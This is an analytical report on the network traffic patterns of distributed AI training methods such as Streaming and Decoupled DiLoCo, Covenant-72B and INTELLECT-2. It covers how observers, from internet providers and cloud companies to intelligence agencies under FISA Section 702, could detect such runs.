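Sending the model in fragments lowers the peak without changing the total. Language models are made up of repeated blocks called layers, and each fragment in these experiments contained three. A model with 24 layers therefore had eight fragments, and the peak was one-eighth of what it would have been if the sites had sent everything at once.

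The three settings give a limit on the duty cycle. In $H$ steps the sites send $P$ fragments, and each may take up to $\tau$ steps, so

$$\text{duty cycle} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{\tau P}{H}\right)$$

For a 24-layer model with $H$ = 100 and $\tau$ = 1, the limit is 8%. Douillard and colleagues kept three layers per fragment for larger models, so their example of a 100-billion-parameter model, which has 108 layers, has 36 fragments. This raises the limit to 36%, or to 100% if each fragment may take up to five steps, the longest delay they recommend. Traffic reaches the limit only if the link is just fast enough to deliver each fragment in the time allowed, and if the limit is 100%, data then flows all the time. On a faster link, each fragment arrives early and leaves a gap.

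In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo needed link speeds of between 1 and 5 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s respectively. The requirement for Streaming DiLoCo hardly grew with model size because larger models have longer steps, which allow more time for each transfer. These figures exclude delays inside the data centres, so real requirements could be higher.

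Spreading out the traffic does very little harm to the model, according to results from real training. With two sites and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss as data-parallel training (2.45) while exchanging 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. Allowing up to ten steps for a fragment to arrive raised the loss of a smaller model by less than 0.2%.

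Streaming DiLoCo still sends data in a regular pattern, because the developer fixes the schedule before training starts. The 24-layer model sends a small burst about every 12 steps instead of a large one every 100. In a footnote, Douillard and colleagues mention a more extreme option, sending a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters, but they did not test it.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites still have to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site can delay all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a version from April 2026 that removes this dependence. A central program called the syncer keeps the shared model. At each step, it collects one fragment of the model from the sites that are ready, merges their versions and returns the result, while the sites continue training.

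The model has 24 fragments and $H$ is 24, so a site sends one fragment and receives one at every step. Because each exchange may take up to two steps, two fragments can be in transit at once. In the formula above, $\tau P/H$ is 2, so there may be no gap.

In most of the experiments, the syncer could go ahead once a single site had reported, and it waited a little longer for the others only if there was time to spare. When a site failed, the remaining sites carried on without it. Only the failed site's traffic would stop, whereas in a blocking design an observer might see every site's regular traffic stop at once.

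The team also worked to make the fragments equal in size. When they divided the model by whole layers, no data was sent at some steps and the traffic came in bursts. When they divided it into smaller blocks of parameters, data was sent at every step, but in uneven amounts. A third method assigns these blocks to the fragments in order of size, largest first, adding each block to whichever fragment is smallest at that point. All three methods produced models of similar quality, so the team chose the third, which had the lowest peak traffic.

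For a model of 12 billion parameters, each fragment has 500 million parameters on average. A fragment takes up 1 GB at 16 bits per parameter or 250 MB at 4 bits, and a site would send this much per step. Sending the whole model in one burst would take 24 GB or 6 GB. If the eight sites in the experiment below combined their fragments in a ring, each would send 1.75 times the fragment's size per step, which is 1.75 GB at 16 bits or about 440 MB at 4 bits. All of these sizes are calculated. Going below 4 bits does not seem practical with this method, since 2 bits raised the loss of a smaller model by 32%.

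Google DeepMind used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions. Sending a 1 GB fragment over the run's 2 to 5 Gb/s links takes between 1.6 and 4 seconds. Each synchronization reliably finished within a single training step, and training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one data centre.

Data-parallel training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large data-parallel run would arrange faster links. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a 20-fold speedup over the realistic alternative than for the claim that near-continuous exchange works over modest links.

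A chart in Douillard's announcement of the 12-billion-parameter run gives the required bandwidth as 0.84 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gb/s for data-parallel training. According to the paper, these figures come from simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres, not from that run. The simulations assume one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit values, and would be 3.3 Gb/s with 16-bit values. With five-second steps, the chart's two figures would fall to 0.17 and 40 Gb/s.

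Even for that scenario, 0.84 Gb/s looks low. One fragment of the 5-billion-parameter model is 0.83 gigabits at 4 bits per parameter, and in a ring of eight data centres, each one sends 1.75 times that amount. Doing so at every step would take about 1.4 Gb/s in each direction. The simulation may have allocated 0.84 Gb/s to each of the two fragments in transit, but the paper does not explain the difference. Data-parallel training would need over a hundred times more bandwidth than either figure.

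### Smooth traffic without any intent to hide

Google DeepMind developed these designs to keep chips busy and to survive hardware failures, and near-constant traffic is a by-product. An observer who searched for large bursts every 20 to 50 minutes could have found Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1, but would have missed the 12-billion-parameter run, which nobody had tried to conceal. Such a search would also miss runs that use DeMo or the Pluralis approach.

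Some training runs will probably still send data in bursts. A developer who switches from blocking to continuous exchange can recover at most the computing time that blocking wastes. For INTELLECT-1's global configuration this was 17%, which is a strong reason to switch. For Covenant-72B it was only 5.5%, and developers who combine heavy compression with fast links may find the simpler blocking design good enough. Their bursts would also be the shortest and sharpest, and so the easiest to notice. A search for bursts could therefore find some runs, but finding none would be only weak evidence that nobody was training.

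### Exchanges that wait for a quiet moment

The interval between exchanges need not be constant either. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers et al., 2026) considers chips that train a model and answer users' requests at the same time. In this set-up, an exchange lasts about 8 seconds and slows any request in progress. A scheduling program therefore chooses when each exchange happens, from 128 to 512 inner steps after the previous one.

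In short runs, the timing within this range made almost no difference to the training loss. For users, the simpler versions of the scheduler did no better than choosing moments at random, but a version that forecast demand reduced the share of late answers from 6.54% to 5.09%. These results come from a model of 135 million parameters on one machine with eight B200 chips, using recorded or artificial requests. Twelftree and colleagues did not test the effect of congestion on a real network.

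The result about training loss matters most to an observer, because if training tolerates irregular intervals, a developer has no need to keep them regular. If every interval from 128 to 512 steps were equally likely, the average would be 320 steps with a standard deviation of 111. Even the second burst after a given one would then be hard to predict, and the autocorrelation would have only a low, broad hump. But a scheduler like this moves exchanges into the gaps between busy periods of inference, so an observer who could see both kinds of traffic might notice that one rises when the other falls.

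### Rhythms that may remain

Traffic that looks constant over minutes can still rise and fall from second to second. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends a new fragment at every step. In the 12-billion-parameter run, each synchronization finished before the step ended, so the link was probably idle for part of each step.

Suppose the steps lasted five seconds. At 5 Gb/s, a 1 GB fragment would take 1.6 seconds to send and leave 3.4 seconds with almost no traffic. One-second counts would show this pulse clearly. Each one-minute count would cover 12 pulses and total about 12 GB, so the counts would barely change from minute to minute.

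The traffic may also follow a slower pattern, with a larger pulse every 24 steps. The balancing method does not split individual blocks of parameters, and the largest block is usually the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In the models that Decoupled DiLoCo measured, this table formed its own fragment, which was much larger than the rest. If the table held 1 billion of the 12 billion parameters, its fragment would be about twice the size of the others. With five-second steps, the data sent each minute would then alternate between about 11.5 and 12.5 GB. An observer could detect this 9% difference on a quiet link, because it repeats 720 times a day, but other traffic or small changes in the length of the steps could easily hide it.

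A late or returning site needs a full copy of the model, which is a large transfer that happens at irregular times. In Decoupled DiLoCo, another site sends the copy and includes the inner optimizer's running totals, so the transfer contains three numbers per parameter. The copy has to arrive within 24 steps to avoid holding up the run. The sending site must therefore send the equivalent of at least three fragments per step in addition to its usual one, so its outgoing traffic at least quadruples during the transfer.

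Observers can also see how traffic changes over the day. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated a run that always kept four sites and borrowed up to twelve more in a daily cycle, when chips were free. If the spare chips were mostly available at night, the run's traffic would be highest while most people were asleep. Traffic from a run with a fixed set of sites would stay nearly level day and night for weeks.

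## Which machines exchange the data?

A flow record includes the address at the other end of each connection, so an observer at one site can list the machines that site exchanges data with. The number of other participants on the list depends on how the run combines its updates. In a run with 20 sites, the list could include two of the other sites, all 19, or none.

### Rings

In a ring, every site passes pieces of the update to the next, so each has only two neighbours however many sites take part. Camilli describes two versions in *Distributed AI fabrics*. In a one-way ring, a site sends everything to one neighbour and receives everything from the other. In a two-way ring, half of the data travels in each direction, so a site sends to and receives from both neighbours. Either way, an observer would see two partners and equal volumes in and out. If the observer also had records from the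 neighbours, they could follow the ring from site to site back to the first.

A site's neighbours may change during a run. INTELLECT-1's software measured link speeds and arranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and the ring also changed when a site left. Over the 42-day run, a site may have exchanged updates with many of the other participants, though with only two in any one round.

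INTELLECT-1's sites also communicated through a virtual private network (VPN), which wraps all traffic between two machines in an encrypted tunnel. The software opened several connections between each pair of sites to increase speed, but an observer outside the tunnel would normally see a single flow. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that the VPN company, Tailscale, carried some of the traffic over its own infrastructure. If so, an observer of that traffic might have seen one of Tailscale's addresses instead of the neighbour's.

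### A central server

The sites can instead send their updates to a server that merges them and returns the result, as the syncer does in Decoupled DiLoCo. Each site then exchanges this data only with the server. If the merged result is as large as one update, each site again sends as much as it receives.

The server is far more conspicuous. With 20 sites, it receives 20 payloads and sends 20 in every round, and its flow records contain the address of every participant. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, a discussion paper for internet engineers, warn that machines in this role concentrate traffic. They also note that training tends to produce a small number of large flows that start and stop at about the same time. An observer at the server would see all of those flows together.

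Pluralis used several such servers in its 40-day run. Machines that held the same part of the model regularly averaged their weights, and each server merged one slice of them. A contributor sent each slice to the server responsible for it and got back a correction of the same size. According to *Agora*, contributors did not merge slices themselves because a contributor leaving partway through would have spoiled the result for everyone. For this part of the traffic, a contributor's flow records would therefore show exchanges with several servers, all run by Pluralis.

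### Direct exchange between all sites

Every site could also send its full update to every other site. *The Life of a Token* (2026) calls this simple but inefficient. With $n$ sites, the network as a whole carries $n(n-1)$ payloads per round, compared with $2(n-1)$ for a ring. For 20 sites, that is 380 payloads instead of 38.

In a version that transfers less data, each site merges one slice, as each of Pluralis's machines did. Each site still contacts all the others but transfers no more data than it would in a ring. In both versions, the flow records of a single site would show the whole run as 19 connections that carry equal amounts of data at about the same time.

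### Covenant-72B and cloud storage

Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through R2, a Cloudflare storage service, without connecting to each other. R2 keeps customers' files in containers called buckets and delivers them over the internet. The arrangement came from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025).

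1. Each participant created its own bucket and posted the credentials for reading it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that the others could find and open it.
2. After 30 inner steps, the site compressed its pseudo-gradient and uploaded the result, about 2 GB, to its own bucket.
3. The validator program read the submissions and chose up to 20 of them. It ran quick checks on all participants, and tested some of the updates by measuring whether they reduced the model's error on a small sample of text.
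4. Every site downloaded the chosen updates from the other participants' buckets, averaged them and updated its copy of the model.

This meant participants did not have to open their firewalls to strangers. It also gave every upload a reliable timestamp, and Cloudflare's worldwide network made transfers fast. However, the whole run depended on one company's service.

In the earlier run, uploads counted only if they arrived in a short window at the end of the round. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues write that sites could upload asynchronously, but the fixed 20-minute computing period would still have kept most uploads close together.

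An observer at one site would see a small upload to Cloudflare's addresses and a much larger download from them in every round. The other participants' addresses would not appear. Because many websites and businesses also use Cloudflare, the site would look like any other customer of a cloud service from the addresses alone.

An observer can learn more from the traffic volumes than from the addresses. Each site uploads one payload and downloads one from every other contributor, so dividing the download by the upload gives the number of other contributors. At the run's average of 16.9 contributors, the result is 15.9. An observer who had guessed this arrangement could therefore estimate the size of the run from a single link, which is not possible with a ring.

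Cloudflare could see every participant. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates each round, uploading 48 GB in total. If all of them also downloaded the chosen updates, Cloudflare delivered about 780 GB per round, or 53 TB per day (calculated). The buckets belonged to different customers, so no single account contained the whole run. But the same machines read the same buckets every round, so Cloudflare could connect the accounts if it kept access records.

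Observers could find this run without traffic records. The credentials were on a public ledger, as Sarfi and colleagues also describe, and Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain to count at least 70 participants over the course of training. The organiser of a secret run would have no reason to publish any of this, so an observer would have to rely on the traffic or on the storage company.

### Twenty sites compared

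Suppose a run has 20 sites and a payload of 2 GB, close to that of Covenant-72B. In a ring, each site sends 2 × 19/20 = 1.9 payloads per round, or 3.8 GB, and receives the same amount. With cloud storage, each site uploads its 2 GB payload and downloads 19 × 2 = 38 GB per round. The table includes figures for the other arrangements. All the figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Arrangement | Partners | Other sites visible | Sent per round | Received per round | Sent : received |
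|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 sites | 2 | 3.8 GB | 3.8 GB | 1 : 1 |
| Central server | 1 server | none | 2 GB | 2 GB | 1 : 1 |
| Direct, full updates | 19 sites | 19 | 38 GB | 38 GB | 1 : 1 |
| Direct, merged in slices | 19 sites | 19 | 3.8 GB | 3.8 GB | 1 : 1 |
| Cloud storage | 1 company | none | 2 GB | 38 GB | 1 : 19 |

Apart from those for cloud storage and the direct exchange of full updates, these figures assume that merged data is no larger than a single update. With Covenant-72B's compression, different sites send different parameters, so merging 20 updates could produce almost 20 times as many values as one update contains. A central server that didn't compress the result again would return nearly 40 GB to each site. Its ratio would then be close to that of cloud storage, so a lopsided ratio suggests which arrangement is in use but doesn't prove it.

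### New sites, training text and coordination messages

In INTELLECT-1, a site that joined late copied the model directly from another participant. The copy included the optimizer's running totals, so it probably contained three 32-bit numbers per parameter, or 120 GB (calculated). These transfers took 30 to 60 minutes, which for 120 GB requires 270 to 530 Mb/s. An observer would see a long one-way transfer, unlike the balanced traffic of the ring.

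Newcomers to the Pluralis run downloaded their copies from cloud storage instead. Each needed only its own part of the model, roughly 1 billion parameters, so the download was about 12 GB (calculated). At 200 Mb/s, the minimum speed Pluralis set for contributors, it would take eight minutes. Such downloads were common, since machines joined the run 669 times in 40 days. In the run that preceded Covenant-72B, a site that joined late could start from an older copy of the model and apply the stored updates made since.

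Training text accounts for much less traffic, about 260 GB per site over Covenant-72B's entire run (calculated). This assumes four bytes per token, because the vocabulary has 262,208 tokens and two bytes can represent only 65,536 values. Sites fetched the text ahead of time, so these downloads did not necessarily follow the timing of the rounds. A model trained on video would need far more data.

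Coordination messages are tiny but are sent throughout training. In INTELLECT-1, each site sent 43,200 heartbeat messages per day to one central store. Even at 1,000 bytes each, these would total only 43 MB per day. In the Pluralis run, machines announced themselves in a shared directory about every 30 seconds, and contributors' machines also sent performance figures to the operator at fixed intervals.

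The destination of these messages may matter more to an observer than their volume. Two sites on opposite sides of a ring never exchange updates directly, but if both send a message to the same address every two seconds for weeks, their flow records share an unusual pattern.

### Splitting the model's layers

Pluralis splits the model between machines. It divided the layers into seven stages, and each stage had copies on several machines. The traffic between stages is mainly activations, the layers' intermediate results.

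In the system *Agora* describes, a program called a trainer, which needs no graphics card, sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage and receives activations in return. It forwards these to a machine in the second stage, and so on to the last stage, which computes the error. The trainer then contacts the same machines in reverse order to obtain the gradients. Activations never travel directly from one contributor to another, so an observer at a contributor's machine would see them travel to and from the trainers' addresses.

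Home connections would be too slow for this traffic without compression. Each stage outputs 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, the output for a 4,096-token sequence is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. Pluralis built the model so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the full output, which reduces the transfer to 6.7 megabits. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another system that splits the model in this way and reports compressing activations by up to 128 times.

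Pluralis planned for up to three forward and three backward passes per second on each machine. In a forward pass, a machine receives one set of numbers and returns one. In a backward pass, it receives two: the gradient and the original input, which the trainer has to resend because the machine keeps nothing from the forward pass. At the maximum rate, a machine would receive about 60 Mb/s and send about 40 Mb/s, more or less continuously (calculated).

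Machines with the same stage also average 5% of their weights every 20 training steps, which is about every 16 minutes at the run's speed of 170,000 tokens per second (calculated). For a stage of a billion parameters, 5% is 100 MB at 16 bits per value, while the activations sent in 16 minutes come to almost 5 GB. If the rest of the traffic were steady, the averaging would raise one minute's outgoing total by about a third. But the trainers constantly shift work between machines according to their speed, which could easily hide such a small increase.

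Training a larger model produces this kind of traffic at a lower rate. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the computation, so a machine of the same speed sends half as much data per second. In DiLoCo, by contrast, model size hardly affects a site's average traffic.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing answers, which separate machines can do without exchanging data with each other. They only need the latest version of the model.

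*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. A central cluster updated the model and sent each new version to relay servers. Contributors' machines downloaded it from the relays, generated answers and uploaded them as files to online storage. Other machines checked the files, and the cluster trained the model on those that passed.

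Each new version was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the machines, at about 590 Mb/s. Each machine chose among the relays at random, favouring faster ones, so its downloads could come from several addresses. The machines sent back far less data. A batch had 4,096 answers, with target lengths averaging 6,000 tokens in the main experiment, which comes to about 100 MB at four bytes per token (calculated).

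Even a machine that wrote the whole batch alone would have received about 600 times as much data as it sent. The contributors wrote more answers than the cluster used, because the cluster discarded problems on which every answer got the same score. But they split the work among many machines, more than 800 according to Epoch AI, so the typical ratio was probably in the tens of thousands or higher.

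A full batch was ready 22 to 29 minutes after the machines received a new version. If new versions followed at about that interval, a machine that fetched all of them would download between 90 and 120 TB in 30 days (calculated). That is more than a site in Covenant-72B would download, although this model was less than half the size.

Prime Intellect considered letting contributors pass the model to each other, but decided against it because they would have seen each other's internet addresses and could have attacked one another. An observer at one contributor's machine would therefore learn the addresses of the relays and the storage service, but not those of the other contributors. The relays' firewalls accepted connections only from machines that were currently taking part, so whoever ran the relays had an up-to-date list of those machines.

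## Who can see the traffic, and in what form?

Each observer sees only the links it operates or taps. Most store a summary of the traffic instead of the packets, so what they can learn depends on how their equipment produces that summary.

### Flow records

A network device builds flow records by grouping packets that share five properties: the sending address, the receiving address, the port number at each end (which separates different connections between the same machines) and the transport protocol. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes the procedure. The device records the time each packet arrived and looks for a matching entry in a table called the flow cache. If there is none, it creates one. Otherwise it adds the packet to the entry's running totals. It closes the record and sends it to storage when the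 connection ends or no packet has arrived for a period such as 30 seconds.

In a blocking design, the 30-second rule separates the rounds. A Covenant-72B site sent nothing to its storage bucket for about 20 minutes between uploads, so each upload would have its own record with a start time, an end time and a byte count. An observer would therefore not have to choose a counting interval.

Decoupled DiLoCo sends data at every training step. If the steps last a few seconds, the connection never goes quiet long enough for the device to close the record, and a single record could cover hours. Operators can also set a maximum duration, after which the device closes the record and opens another. With a maximum of five minutes, the observer gets five-minute totals, which don't show the pulse at each step.

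The addresses and ports in a flow record are less informative than they once were. Pekár and colleagues point out that most kinds of application now use the same encrypted web connections, and that one address in a shared cloud can belong to several unrelated services.

### What packet sampling keeps and what it loses

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 million packets per second if they average 1,000 bytes. Updating the flow cache for every packet can take too much processing, so on fast links a device may examine only one packet in $N$. The examples below use $N$ = 1,000, but operators choose their own rates.

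A full-sized internet packet carries about 1,450 bytes of data, so a 2 GB upload takes about 1.4 million packets. A device that samples one in 1,000 records about 1,400 of them. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of the original number, and with $k$ samples its typical error is

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With 1,400 samples the error is 2.7%, so the estimate will usually be within 0.1 GB of the true 2 GB. The larger download, at 37.4 GB, produces about 26,000 samples, which lowers the error to 0.6%.

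Sampling therefore preserves traffic volumes well enough for an observer to estimate the number of contributors to Covenant-72B from the ratio of a site's download to its upload. With 15.9 other contributors, an estimate from a single sampled round would usually be within about one contributor of the true number. Averaging over a day of rounds would nearly eliminate the sampling error.

Sampling loses far more information about the timing of individual packets. If the 2 GB upload takes 70 seconds, its packets leave about 50 microseconds apart, but the sampled ones are about 50 milliseconds apart. The observer can't recover the original gaps or tell which packets came directly after each other. Even without sampling, a clock that counts in milliseconds would give about 20 consecutive packets the same timestamp.

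None of this hides the rounds, because samples 50 milliseconds apart still show when the upload began and ended to within a fraction of a second. That is far more precise than an observer needs for bursts that return every 21 minutes. The missing packets matter more for encrypted-traffic classification. According to Pekár and colleagues, recent methods increasingly rely on the sizes and directions of the first packets in a connection and the gaps between them. Sampling one packet in 1,000 gives about a 3% chance of catching at least one of the first 30.

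Sampling also obscures small, regular messages. If each of an INTELLECT-1 site's 43,200 daily heartbeats fits into one packet, the device would record about 43 of them, at irregular intervals averaging 33 minutes. The observer would learn that the site was in contact with that address all day, but not that it sent a message every two seconds. In any one hour, the device would have a 17% chance of recording no heartbeats.

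### The companies along the route

The access provider, which connects a site to the internet, has the most complete view of that site. Everything the site sends and receives over the public internet crosses the provider's equipment, and the provider knows the customer's name and address. It can count every byte at the customer's connection without sampling, and has to if it bills by volume. It sees the other sites only if they are also its customers. If a site divides its traffic between two access providers, each sees only part of it.

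A backbone operator carries traffic between other networks over long distances. It sees pieces of many runs but may not see all of any one site's traffic. Suppose 20 sites form a ring and a quarter of the connections between neighbours cross one operator's network. The operator would see five connections, which would involve about nine of the 20 sites if the five were randomly selected (calculated). It may also see only one direction of a connection, because the two directions of internet traffic often take different routes. An operator that carries a site's uploads but not its downloads can't calculate the ratio between them.

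An internet exchange is a place where networks connect to pass traffic directly to each other. Its operator can see only the traffic that members send through its equipment. Traffic between two sites with the same access provider may never leave that provider's network, and traffic between two networks with a private connection bypasses the exchange.

A cloud company that stores the updates sees every participant, as Cloudflare could in Covenant-72B. One that rents out the chips sees all the traffic of the sites it hosts, and knows who pays for each site and what hardware it uses. If a developer rents from several companies, each sees its own sites' traffic and the outside addresses they communicate with.

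What a buyer of commercial flow data can see depends on which networks supply the seller and how heavily they sample. Combining data from several networks could reveal more of a training run than data from any one of them, though there would be gaps where networks had not contributed. Legal access to bought records is also contested. The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed during the 2023–2024 Congress, would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying for certain customer records, including those held by intermediary internet providers. The bill is evidence that legislators took such purchases seriously, but not that any agency has bought flow records detailed enough to show a training run.

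Companies keep records for different lengths of time, depending on their own policies and the law. Pekár and colleagues note that some operators may have to keep traffic measurements for a set period in case criminal investigators need them. Noticing a run in progress does not require long retention, since even 30 days of records would cover about 2,000 of Covenant-72B's rounds. Long retention matters more for reconstructing a finished run. Covenant-72B's 5,500 rounds took at least 81 days (calculated), so an investigator who started on the last day would need records at least that old to see the first round.

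### Relays and virtual private networks

A relay is a machine that receives traffic and forwards it to its real destination. A VPN usually works the same way when its traffic passes through the VPN company's servers. An observer near either participant then sees the relay's address instead of the other participant's, but the company that runs the relay sees both addresses.

Forwarding doesn't by itself change how much data passes or when. Someone with records from both sides of the relay could match a 2 GB transfer going in with one of about the same size coming out moments later. With records from only one side, the observer could still see the rounds but not where the data went.

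A tunnel can also distort calculations based on volume, because it merges connections. TCP, the internet's most common transport protocol, confirms the arrival of data with small packets sent in the opposite direction. If a site confirms every second packet, a 37.4 GB download produces about 0.7 GB of these confirmations (calculated). Without a tunnel, they belong to the download's connection, but an observer of tunnelled traffic would count them as part of the upload, which would appear to be 2.7 GB instead of 2 GB. Dividing the download by the upload would then suggest 14 other contributors instead of the actual 19.

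### Fibre between a company's own data centres

Traffic between a large developer's own data centres may never cross the public internet. In that case, neither consumer access providers nor internet exchanges would carry it. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, September 2024) described a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. Google was upgrading the newer ones with high-capacity fibre. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis that large cloud companies could also use the vast amount of dark fibre in the United States.

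An outsider's view of the traffic depends on who operates the equipment at the ends of the fibre. If the developer leases a working connection, the telecommunications company runs that equipment and can measure how much data passes. Depending on the type of service, it may also see addresses. If the developer leases dark fibre and attaches its own equipment, the cable's owner knows the customer, the route and the two ends, but has no byte counts or flow records. In that case, only the developer and anyone who has physically tapped the cable can observe the traffic.

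Even someone who tapped the cable might learn little. Optical equipment normally keeps transmitting when there is no data to send, so light in the fibre does not indicate a transfer. The observer would have to decode the signal to find the packets, and if the developer encrypts the whole connection rather than just the content of each packet, the addresses and sizes may be hidden too.

A government looking for this kind of run would probably learn more from building permits, electricity use and fibre contracts than from traffic. Traffic monitoring misses what travels over private fibre, but the companies using it are mainly those that are easiest to find by other means. A smaller developer could also lease fibre. If it rented a ready-made cluster like WhiteFibre's, WhiteFibre could see the traffic between the two data centres, but an ordinary internet provider could not.

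### Section 702 and whom it can reach

An intelligence agency can get access to several of these positions at once if the law lets it compel companies to help. The main American power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification that sets out the rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government can then order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target.

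Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* and the section that follows it, the government may not intentionally target anyone known to be in the United States, or an American anywhere. It also may not intentionally collect a communication if it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. The table applies these rules to several possible training runs, assuming that the government treats each run as a foreign-intelligence matter and that a US company can provide access to the traffic.

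| Developer | Location of sites | Could Section 702 reach the traffic between sites? |
|---|---|---|
| American | All in the United States | No |
| American | Some abroad | Not by targeting the developer |
| Foreign, based abroad | All in the United States | No, but it could reach traffic between the sites and the developer's staff abroad |
| Foreign, based abroad | Some in the United States | Yes, between a US site and a foreign one |
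| Foreign, based abroad | All abroad | Yes, if the traffic passes through the United States |

The rules were written with people's messages in mind, and the NSA (National Security Agency) uses e-mail as its example of a communication. It is less clear how they apply to machines exchanging pseudo-gradients, so the table is an interpretation rather than settled law.

Section 702 also requires a target. An agency that already suspects a foreign developer could collect traffic to and from that developer's addresses. The section does not authorise the agency to collect everyone's traffic and search for bursts every 21 minutes, so it is better suited to following up a suspicion than to discovering an unknown training run.

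### The 2024 change to who must help

The list of companies that the government can compel already included telecommunications carriers and providers of remote computing services. In 2023, the courts that oversee FISA ruled that one type of company was not on it. The type is classified, but Goitein (2026), in testimony critical of the programme, cites reporting that it was a data centre for cloud computing.

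Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with "access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excluded homes, restaurants, hotels and community facilities such as libraries. Read literally, the new wording covers a company that rents out data-centre space but doesn't operate its customers' computers. It could also cover one that maintains fibre for others. These companies may have access to a training run that no consumer provider can see.

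According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee intended the new definition to apply much more narrowly, and expected the government to use it only for the type of company in the court case. The committee described the number of companies the government planned to ask for help as "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to report to Congress every six months on how it was applying the definition.

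Goitein objects that the government's promise of restraint does not bind later administrations. She also argues that many of the companies now covered cannot separate one customer's communications from everyone else's, so they may have to give the NSA direct access to their equipment. That would apply to a data-centre landlord, who has no control over what tenants send. With that access, the NSA could technically observe much more than its targets' traffic, although the law would still restrict what it could collect. Goitein's argument shows what the law's wording permits, but is not evidence that the NSA has used it this way.

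### How long the NSA can keep what it collects

*Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) generally allow the NSA to keep unreviewed data for five years after the certification it was collected under expires. If a certification expires in March 2027, the NSA could therefore keep that data until March 2032. The NSA must normally destroy purely domestic communications when it recognises them, with exceptions that include significant foreign intelligence from a properly chosen target.

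The rules are looser for encrypted data. The NSA can keep such data for as long as it takes to decrypt them or while using them to break other codes, and for five years after decryption. Training traffic is nearly always encrypted, so this exception could apply. But an agency interested in the traffic pattern of a training run would have little reason to keep the packets. One Covenant-72B site could produce 80 TB a month, while the times, addresses and byte counts of the transfers would fit in a small file.

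### What remains of Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues because a transition rule keeps existing orders and instructions to companies in force until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants stricter limits on the programme, the court approved the current certifications on March 17, 2026. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

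Defense One (2026) reported that it was less clear at the time of the repeal whether agencies could add new targets under the certifications already approved. This matters for a training run that started after the repeal, because its developer might not have been a target before. There was also concern that companies might stop cooperating, though the government can ask the court to force them. In a 2008 precedent, Yahoo refused to comply after an earlier law had expired, and the court ruled that the instruction was still valid.

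Some senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics, whose long-standing demands include a warrant requirement, oppose a renewal without major reforms. Congress had not renewed the law by November 20, when Sledge reported on the dispute.

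If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which could be difficult when the target is a private foreign company secretly training a model. The Congressional Research Service notes an exception for communications channels that only foreign powers use. With the Attorney General's certification, the president can authorise surveillance of these channels for up to a year without a court order. The exception might cover a private fibre link between two sites run by a foreign government, but it would not cover an ordinary company's link.

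These are American rules for surveillance inside the United States. Agencies can collect information abroad under other powers, and a run with sites in several countries would be subject to the laws of each.

### Known capabilities and conjecture

According to its own procedures, the NSA collects internet traffic "upstream", from the networks that carry it, as well as from the companies that hold users' accounts. Goitein estimates that nearly a billion communications a year are collected under Section 702. The agency can therefore compel network companies to help, pick out the traffic of chosen targets and store it for years. If it knew the addresses of a foreign developer's sites, it should easily be able to record the volume and timing of the traffic between them.

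An agency might be able to do the same for everyone, but this is conjecture. Equipment that picks out a target's packets has to examine many others to find them, so in principle it could also count the bytes and record the times of all the traffic that passes. That would give an agency something close to a backbone operator's flow records, possibly without sampling and from several operators at once. However, the published rules describe collecting targets' communications, not keeping a permanent record of everyone's traffic patterns, and the ability to build such a record is not evidence that one exists.

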